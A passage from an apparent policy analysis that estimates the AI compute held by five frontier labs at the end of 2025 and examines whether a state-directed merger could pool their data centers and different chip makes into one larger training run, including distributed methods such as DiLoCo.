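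|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's prospectus and satellite images |
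| All five | 6.13 million | | |

Berg and Ho's factor of four or five therefore looks somewhat high. Merging five labs multiplies the largest lab's compute by five only if all five have the same amount, and SpaceXAI had about a third as much as OpenAI. SpaceXAI is also the only one of the five whose compute would increase tenfold in a merger.

If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach 6.13 million H100e by itself in about 11 months.

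### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total compute over several years. By its own figures, it had 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023. That tripled to 0.6 GW within a year, then more than tripled again to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. The mix affects the estimate because Nvidia's newer GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s with about 1.4 times the power of one.

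The 1.9 GW might include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips than estimated, but Epoch AI gives this only a 10 percent chance. An estimate based on spending is nearly the same. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests 1.64 million H100e at market prices.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX's prospectus lists the chips in each phase of its Memphis data centers, and satellite images show roughly when each phase was ready. Epoch AI's documentation gives a total of 635,000 H100e rather than 615,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

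The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent its investors in April 2026, as reported by Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's compute, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Public evidence about Anthropic's data centers fits that estimate fairly well. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic probably has to itself, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A campus in Mississippi may have added 200,000. Both use Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips. Anthropic has since reported using more than a million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 660,000 H100e.

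Spending suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo puts Anthropic's power at about 74 percent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had 42 percent of OpenAI's compute, the five labs would have had 5.7 million H100e, or 3.3 times OpenAI's total. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it probably pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's.

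The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the weakest, because neither parent company discloses how much compute its lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and that DeepMind gets 57 percent of the other half. Together these make up 46 percent of Google's running compute, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

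Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of these to the lab and the rest mostly to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements Meta's users see. It calls this estimate "pretty rough".

### How much the ratio could change

Errors in these estimates partly cancel out. If the largest lab has more compute than Epoch AI estimates, the total is higher too, so the ratio between them changes by less than the estimate does.

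| Assumption | All five labs (H100e) | Largest lab (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs at their medians | 6.1 million | OpenAI, 1.74 million | 3.5 |
| OpenAI at the bottom of its range | 5.6 million | DeepMind, 1.58 million | 3.6 |
| OpenAI at the top of its range | 6.6 million | OpenAI, 2.19 million | 3.0 |
| DeepMind at the top of its range | 7.1 million | DeepMind, 2.55 million | 2.8 |
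| Labs as unequal as the ranges allow | 5.8 million | DeepMind, 2.55 million | 2.3 |
| Labs as equal as the ranges allow | 5.7 million | Four labs tied at 1.25 million | 4.6 |

The last two cases are very unlikely, since they require several estimates to be badly wrong at once. The true ratio is probably a little under 3.5, because OpenAI and DeepMind are close enough that either could have been the largest, and whichever was ahead probably had more than 1.74 million H100e.

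The ratio also depends on whether a lab's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. Counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent, which would lower the ratio to about 3.0. But OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research, so Epoch AI's choice seems reasonable for judging what a merger would add.

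### What a tenfold gain would take

Ten times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 17.4 million H100e. About 16 million were running worldwide, so even a program that took all of them would fall slightly short.

| Pool | Running at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Who would lose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five labs | 6.1 million | 3.5 | The labs' separate programs and their customers |
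| The labs plus the rest of Google's and Meta's fleets | 8.1–8.8 million | About 5 | Google's cloud customers; search, advertising and social media |
| All US-owned AI chips | At least 12 million | At least 7 | Customers of every US cloud company; smaller AI developers |
| All AI chips in the world | 16 million | 9 | Everyone else, including Chinese companies |

The total for the second pool is uncertain because Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Epoch AI doesn't publish how many. Adding Google's and Meta's fleets to the other labs' compute would count those chips twice. Anthropic had up to about 650,000 H100e that weren't Trainium chips, so the overlap can't be larger than that.

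The figure for US-owned chips is a minimum because it leaves out CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies. The five hyperscalers, all American, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If they also owned 71 percent of the chips that were running, they had about 11.4 million H100e. SpaceX's data centers bring the total to almost 12 million. Some of these chips are in other countries, where the US government might find it harder to direct their use.

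The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI reaches 16 million by assuming chips take three months to install. If they take six months, only 12 million were running and the world had less than seven times OpenAI's compute.

Going from the five labs' chips to all US-owned chips would roughly double the pool, but other users would lose a lot. Many companies rent the chips to run openly available models or to work on images, video, biology and robotics. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. A government might accept these losses in a war, but in peacetime the companies and their customers would have strong reasons to resist. A program limited to the labs' chips would gain only a factor of three or four.

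### Why the state would have to direct the cloud companies

Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would mainly give the state rental contracts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic now intends to set up data centers of its own rather than rely entirely on landlords (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

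A lab's contracts can involve many other companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies are building five data centers, with a total capacity of 1.43 GW, and will rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and Google have promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. A government that wanted to reassign this compute would have to keep up the payments or settle with the lenders.

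Directing the hyperscalers would be simpler in one respect, because orders to five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI notes that Google alone owns about a quarter of it, mainly because it designs its own chips.

But a hyperscaler can't hand over its whole fleet without breaking commitments to others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these companies mainly use their fleets to rent chips to customers, supply their own AI labs, and run AI features in products such as search. Epoch AI doesn't know which use takes the largest share. So even if the government knew exactly how many chips a company owns, it might not know how many it could take without disrupting essential services.

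### Whether the largest lab is pulling away

A year earlier, merging the labs would have multiplied the largest lab's compute by almost the same factor. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's median estimates were 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta's lab, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for SpaceXAI. Together they had 1.46 million, 3.5 times DeepMind's total. All five then grew very quickly, and OpenAI probably passed DeepMind. Anthropic's estimate grew the fastest, by a factor of 5.7, but part of that growth may come from a change in method, because Epoch AI estimated its compute from spending in 2024 and from power in 2025.

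OpenAI's lead over Anthropic probably widened a little in 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts by others that each company would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which now looks too high for Anthropic. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 gives an expected capacity of just over 3.5 GW at the end of 2026 and a target of doubling it in 2027, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). The 2026 figure is within the range of 3 to 4 GW that OpenAI's memo had predicted for Anthropic.

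| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) | 10 GW or more (its own forecast) |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | Over 3.5 GW (its own forecast) | About 7 GW (its own target) |
| OpenAI's lead | 1.4 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.4 times or more |

OpenAI forecasts that it will have a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). By April 2026 it had signed contracts for 10 GW (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026), but it can take years to turn a contract into a working data center. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or can end early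 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

Power is a better guide than spending to how many chips Anthropic has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but about half of that went on short-term contracts at higher prices, so its stock of chips has grown more slowly than its spending.

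SpaceXAI has fallen further behind. It had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, after its parent company rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Google began renting about 280,000 of that in October. If OpenAI ends the year with about 7 million, as Epoch AI's growth estimate implies, SpaceXAI will have less than an eighth as much.

A merger at the end of 2026 would therefore probably multiply the leader's compute by less than 3.5. The five labs would together have 18.2 million H100e, or 2.6 times OpenAI's compute, if OpenAI has 7 million, Anthropic 3.7 million and SpaceXAI 0.8 million, and if the compute of DeepMind and Meta's lab has grown 2.6-fold, in line with Epoch AI's latest figure for annual growth in world capacity. DeepMind's compute is the main uncertainty. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and if Google kept most of them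 for DeepMind, the ratio could be higher or DeepMind could be the largest lab.

The size advantage of a wider pool over the leading lab is also shrinking. At the end of 2025, all the chips running in the world had nine times OpenAI's compute. If world capacity grows between 2.6-fold and threefold in 2026 while OpenAI's grows fourfold, the multiple will fall to six or seven. Epoch AI finds that growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

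### The largest single sites

Even the largest data center holds only a small part of the compute that could be pooled. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, had about 1.11 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what the five labs together had almost a year earlier. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027.

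New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) against 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips do less calculation per watt than Colossus 2's newer Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which OpenAI probably uses, had 446,000 H100e in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that it will have 4.5 million by the second quarter of 2028, nearly three quarters of what all five labs together had at the end of 2025.

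Until then, a merged program would have to use chips spread over dozens of sites. Google's chips are especially scattered. It has more than a dozen of the large data centers that Epoch AI tracks, and most hold fewer than 200,000 H100e.

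## Whether rival firms' data centers and chips can train one model

A merged program would start with dozens of data centers in different states and several makes of chip, mainly Nvidia's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training one model across distant sites looks feasible, although the published tests are far smaller than a frontier run. Combining different makes of chip in one run is harder. The program could avoid most of this difficulty by giving each make a separate job, but then only some of the pooled chips would pretrain the model.

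### How developers divide a run among chips

One H100 chip would need about 40,000 years to do the calculations in Grok 4's training run, and a model that size wouldn't fit in its memory. So developers divide the work among many chips, usually in three ways at once. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's weights (the gradient), and update them.

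Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip does part of a large matrix multiplication, and the chips combine their results before the next layer can start. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, note that each block of layers needs two of these exchanges for the forward pass alone. The exchanges are so frequent that the chips need the very fast links inside a single server or rack.

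Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, like an assembly line. Each group sends its results only to the next group, so slower links between servers are good enough. But a slow group holds up the whole line.

In data parallelism, each group has a complete copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. They exchange data only once per step, but the amount is as large as the model.

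Data parallelism is the natural way to split a training run between sites because it requires them to exchange data least often. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Whether distance would slow a run

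Epoch AI worked out what a much larger run would need. In its hypothetical plan, data centers sit next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A ring with 4,800 km of fiber would connect the data centers, which together would have 10 GW of power and about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In 100 days they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

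The first thing to calculate is how long each step takes. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the improvement is very small. Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens for this run:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Exchanging gradients between sites adds at most 5 percent to each training step if the exchange takes less than 250 milliseconds. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links that carry 6 petabits per second can send that in about 190 milliseconds. A signal also takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber, so the whole exchange takes around 220 milliseconds.

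A 100-day run would therefore take at most 105 days, and less if the sites exchange some of the data while they are still calculating. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers.

The fleet in Epoch AI's example is equivalent to about 9.3 million H100s, 50% more than the five labs' combined total at the end of 2025, so a merged fleet wouldn't be too big for this method. But every site in the example is new, uses the same chips and has a network designed for this run. The links between sites would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and rival firms' existing sites have no such links. SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to nearby campuses shows that sites without a suitable network can do much worse than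 Epoch AI's calculation suggests.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure and make a run harder to manage, and fiber that crosses state lines needs many permits. A state program could speed up the permits, but it would also have to satisfy the intelligence specialists who told the Harris brothers that links between campuses were too vulnerable.

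Microsoft has partly built such a network. Its *Infinite scale* describes dedicated fiber linking its Fairwater data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single site. But it did not report training a model across both sites when it announced the link, and it emphasizes that customers can place different kinds of work, such as pretraining and data generation, wherever there is room.

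### Algorithms that need less communication

Researchers at Google have tried to reduce the amount of data that sites exchange. Their method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), dates from 2023 and works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, often between 24 and 100, without contacting the others.
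3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The sites then average these differences.
4. A second optimizer (a rule for updating weights) treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which works better than simply averaging the copies.
5. The updated weights go back to every site, and the next round begins.

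With M sites and rounds of H steps, the average in the third step is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (shared weights at the start − site's weights after H steps)

The sites exchange data once every H steps, so the total falls by a factor of H. In this first version, they still send the whole model at once and pause training while they do. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the sites send one fragment of the model at a time, continue training while it travels, and compress each number to 4 bits. In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) were enough to keep the chips calculating 95 percent of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps.

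All the sites still had to move through the rounds together, so one slow or broken site delayed the others. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, presented a version without that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can go ahead with fragments from as few as one group, though it waits briefly to see whether others are nearly ready. It then combines them, giving each group this weight:

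weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Groups that have processed more text since the last update count for more. A group that drops out misses some updates and catches up when it returns.

The best-known result comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers. This method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Without the 4-bit compression, it needed 3.3 Gbps, still a sixtieth of what ordinary data parallelism needed.

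Google also tested the method on real sites, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, but the paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived because a serious conventional run would have reserved much more bandwidth. The more useful comparison is with DiLoCo training inside one data center, which took about as long.

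The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In Google's main comparison, they averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, and the conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) had found that DiLoCo compares better as models grow. With eight copies of a 35-million-parameter model, its loss (a measure of prediction error) was 3.9 percent higher than with data parallelism. At 2.4 billion parameters, its loss was 1.1 percent higher with eight copies and slightly lower with two. Later runs with up to 10 billion parameters fitted the trend.

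However, more copies made the results worse at every size. A merged program with dozens of sites would probably benefit from linking neighboring sites tightly and treating each cluster as one group.

These tests are very small by frontier standards. One of the largest runs in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's run used roughly 17,000 times as much. The trend with size is encouraging, but relying on the method for a record-breaking run without first trying it at intermediate scales would be a considerable risk.

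If it did work at that scale, the program would need very little new fiber. In Epoch AI's example, the sites would send one twenty-fourth of the model each step, at 4 bits per number. That is 12 terabits every 4.8 seconds, or about 2.5 terabits per second. Epoch AI's design has 120 fiber pairs along the route, and one pair could easily carry that.

### How much a larger fleet loses to broken chips

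Merging fleets also makes failures more frequent. In an ordinary run every chip has to finish its part of each step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulates fleets in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary run that stops at each failure | Ordinary run that continues with the remaining chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups |
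|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The percentages are the share of the fleet's time spent on useful training. Google compares 88 percent with 27 percent in its announcement, but comparing it with 58 percent is fairer because large labs already have ways to continue a run after a failure.

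On these figures, a merger that quadrupled a run from 600,000 chips to 2.4 million would multiply its useful work by only 2.3 with ordinary training, but by 3.6 with 16 groups under Decoupled DiLoCo.

But the assumed failure rate is probably too high. *AXLearn* (Zhou 2026), a presentation about Apple's training system, says that hardware breaks every few hours in a job with 32,768 chips. At the assumed rate of one failure per chip per year, it would break every 16 minutes. If the true rate is a tenth of Google's assumption, an ordinary run on 2.4 million chips would still spend more than 80 percent of its time on useful work. Failures would therefore reduce the gain from merging somewhat, but not cancel it.

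### What makes different chips hard to combine

Software is the first difficulty. Programs for Nvidia chips rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and AMD has its own equivalent, ROCm. Labs tune much of their code to particular chips, so code that runs fast on one company's chips may run slowly on another's or not at all.

Apple's AXLearn system can use the same code to train a model on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium2, though each run in Zhou's comparison used only one make of chip. For a model with 70 billion parameters, utilization was 68 percent on TPUs, 40 percent on Nvidia H100s and 25 percent on Trainium2. The chips themselves may explain some of the difference. If less mature Trainium code is also a cause, a merged program would at first get much less from Amazon's chips than their peak speed suggests.

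The chips also need a way to exchange data. Each maker supplies a communication library for its own hardware, and Nvidia's doesn't work with AMD's. General-purpose libraries can connect the two by copying data through each server's main memory, but this is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system, which took more than 30,000 lines of code. It sends data directly between the memories of different makes of chip, while ordinary processors manage the transfer. It achieved 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a general-purpose library. Averaging gradients across makes still ran at no more than 71 percent of the speed that the slower make achieved alone.

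Differences in memory can waste even more compute. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) describe two unnamed makes of chip, X and Y. X trained almost twice as fast as Y but had half the memory. When the researchers divided a 32-layer model by speed, with 21 layers on X and 11 on Y, X ran out of memory. When they divided it by memory, with 8 layers on X and 24 on Y, the model trained, but X was idle 59 percent of the time. The pair reached only 35 percent of their combined speed, which was slower than Y alone.

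MemX searches for better divisions automatically. One of its methods has chips with little memory recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them. Meng and colleagues took measurements on about 20 chips and only simulated larger fleets.

Number formats and rounding cause subtler problems. Nvidia's newest chips can work with 4-bit numbers and the H100 can't, so a run that combined them would have to use a format both support, and the newer chips would lose some of their advantage. Even in the same format, different chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model on four makes of chip and compared its loss with a run on Nvidia's A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, below their acceptable limit of 1.5 percent, but they compared only the first 300 steps, and a frontier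 run may have more than a million.

### What mixed fleets have achieved

Combining generations of one company's chips is the easiest case. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with Decoupled DiLoCo on two generations of TPU, v6e and v5p. The slowest group of chips was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added further variation in speed to make the test harder. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when the system waited for every group and 100 percent when it didn't, and the model did about equally well on tests either way.

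Combining chips from different makers has also worked on a small scale. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected one server of eight AMD chips to one of eight Nvidia chips. The pair trained a model with 8 billion parameters at 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, and one with 7 billion at 94 percent. The two makes were already well matched, since the AMD server alone was only a few percent slower than the mixed system. The runs lasted just 500 steps, and training often froze during development, which took a lot of debugging to fix.

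Hu and colleagues put each make of chip in its own pipeline stage, so the two makes exchanged only the results passed from one stage to the next. In H2, Tang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used the same approach with many more chips, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four unnamed types. The mixed fleet processed text at 104 percent of the combined speed of four separate single-type fleets. It was faster because chips with plenty of memory took the early stages, which need more of it, so the other chips could work more efficiently.

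But H2 needed a larger batch to do this. With the batch kept at the size used for a single type of chip, the mixed fleet reached only 77 percent. That figure is the better guide to a merged frontier run, which would probably already use about the largest useful batch. Apple met the same limit in a run with 32,768 chips. *AXLearn* (2025), an earlier paper on Apple's system, attributes part of the fall in utilization to keeping the batch small enough for the model to learn well.

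The H2 fleet was also tiny compared with what a merged program would use. Its 1,024 chips had a combined stated speed equal to that of fewer than 400 H100s.

Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model on Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips in a single run. In the published tests that combine chips from different makers, the listed hardware doesn't include TPUs or Trainium, and most of these tests involve a few servers at one location.

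Decoupled DiLoCo may be the most promising way to train one model on different firms' chips. Each group of chips sends its weights to software running on ordinary processors, so a group of TPUs would never have to exchange data directly with a group of Nvidia chips. Google's researchers say each group can use whatever hardware suits it, but they have reported results only for TPUs. A project that used several makes of chip would still have to write efficient code for each and check that differences in how they round numbers didn't harm training.

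The method might also help a government that could claim other firms' chips for only part of the day. In one experiment, Google's researchers started with four groups and added up to 12 more at intervals, imitating chips that become free at night. The extra chips cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary data parallelism. With smaller additions, data parallelism was slower than with no extra chips.

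### Giving each make of chip its own job

A merged program could avoid most of these problems by using one make of chip for each job. It could pretrain on Nvidia chips and use TPUs and Trainium for work that splits easily, such as reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from graded results. The attempts, called rollouts, don't depend on one another. A data center that produces them needs a recent copy of the model and sends back mostly text. Sending a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, over a 100 Gbps link would take less than three minutes.

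Generating artificial training data and serving customers are just as easy to separate. These jobs use a lot of compute. Epoch AI says its 10 GW example assumes pure pretraining as a worst case, and it expects that in practice much of the compute would go to rollouts and artificial data.

Pretraining on Nvidia chips alone would mean a smaller run than using all five labs' chips. OpenAI, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips, had about 3.4 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. That is 1.9 times OpenAI's total, compared with 3.5 times for all five labs. The other chips would still help by taking over inference and data generation that now occupy Nvidia chips. But the program would struggle to do a pretraining run close to 3.5 times the size of one OpenAI could do by itself, unless OpenAI would otherwise have to keep much of its own fleet on other work.

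### How long the preparations would take

Epoch AI's network would need about 240 strands of fiber along a 4,800 km (3,000-mile) route, or some 716,000 miles of strand. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. If Microsoft counts each strand separately, as the industry usually does, Epoch AI's design needs about six times as much. But one cable can hold all 240 strands, so crews would have to dig only one route, and several companies could share the work. Building the network in one to two years seems plausible with government help on permits.

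Moving code to new chips could be quicker. Anthropic already uses all three main makes of chip, so a merged program would have engineers who know them. Getting a lab's model to run on an unfamiliar chip might take a few months, and training it efficiently might take closer to a year, though AI coding tools could shorten both. The times in this table are rough estimates based on this.

| Approach | Main preparation | Time before a large run could start |
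|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips at many sites, exchanging gradients at every step | New fiber, switches and permits | 1–2 years |
| Nvidia chips at many sites, using a form of DiLoCo | Trials at increasing scale | 6–12 months |
| Pretraining on Nvidia chips, other work on other makes | Moving inference and rollout code to other chips | 3–9 months, plus any work needed to link the Nvidia sites |
| All makes in one pretraining run | Efficient code for every make, then trials at increasing scale | 1–2 years, with a real chance of failure |

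OpenAI could close the lead that a merger gives in about 11 months at its recent rate of growth, or a 1.9-fold lead in less than six months, so even the shorter preparations would use up much of the lead. The merged fleet would also be growing in the meantime, but a program that spent two years building a network before its first large run would probably start that run later than OpenAI could have started one of the same size on its own. Pooling existing sites is therefore most likely to bring a larger run sooner if DiLoCo works at frontier scale, or if the program can fit the run into a few sites that already have fast links.

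## How much of a pooled fleet would go to one training run

A merged program could link all its sites and still do a fairly small training run if most of its chips were busy with other work. Labs already use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest for experiments and serving customers. A lab can therefore make a run larger by assigning it more of the chips the lab already has. At the end of 2025, reassigning chips this way could have enlarged a run by more than a merger would have.

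### How the labs divide their compute

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
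| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. The spending figures for them and for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports for Anthropic. Denain and Wu estimated the shares in the last column, using slightly different periods for the two Chinese companies.

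To get those shares, Denain and Wu needed the cost of each company's final runs, which none of the three publishes. For most models they started from an estimate of the FLOP used in training and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price of a chip for an hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and, for pretraining, a utilization of 15 to 35 percent. They then divided the total by the company's spending on R&D compute, allowing one quarter between that spending and a model's release.

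The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. OpenAI's R&D total includes research compute that the company was writing off over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. If it meant four, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7 percent of it.

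These figures are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips used for experiments are idle more of the time, between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilization of its final runs, the 9.6 percent of spending that went to final runs would have paid for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

A lab can also concentrate its chips on one large run for months, so a yearly average understates the share that the run uses while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 384,000 that year, so it probably had around 200,000 during the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips for several months.

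By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. The company's accounts are roughly consistent with this split. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, while its cost of revenue, which includes inference, was $7.5 billion.

### What one lab could do with its whole fleet

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose it had stopped all other work for 100 days and trained one model with 8-bit numbers. Each H100e has a peak 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A utilization of 30 percent, the bottom of the usual range, allows for the difficulty of running so many chips together:

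1.74 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 18 times the compute of Grok 4's run, or nine times with 16-bit numbers. The five labs together could have done about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Share of the fleet used for 100 days | OpenAI alone (FLOP) | Five labs pooled (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6%, enough for OpenAI to match Grok 4's run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| One third, about GPT-4.5's likely share in 2024 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
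| Half, about what OpenAI uses for all R&D | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| All | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

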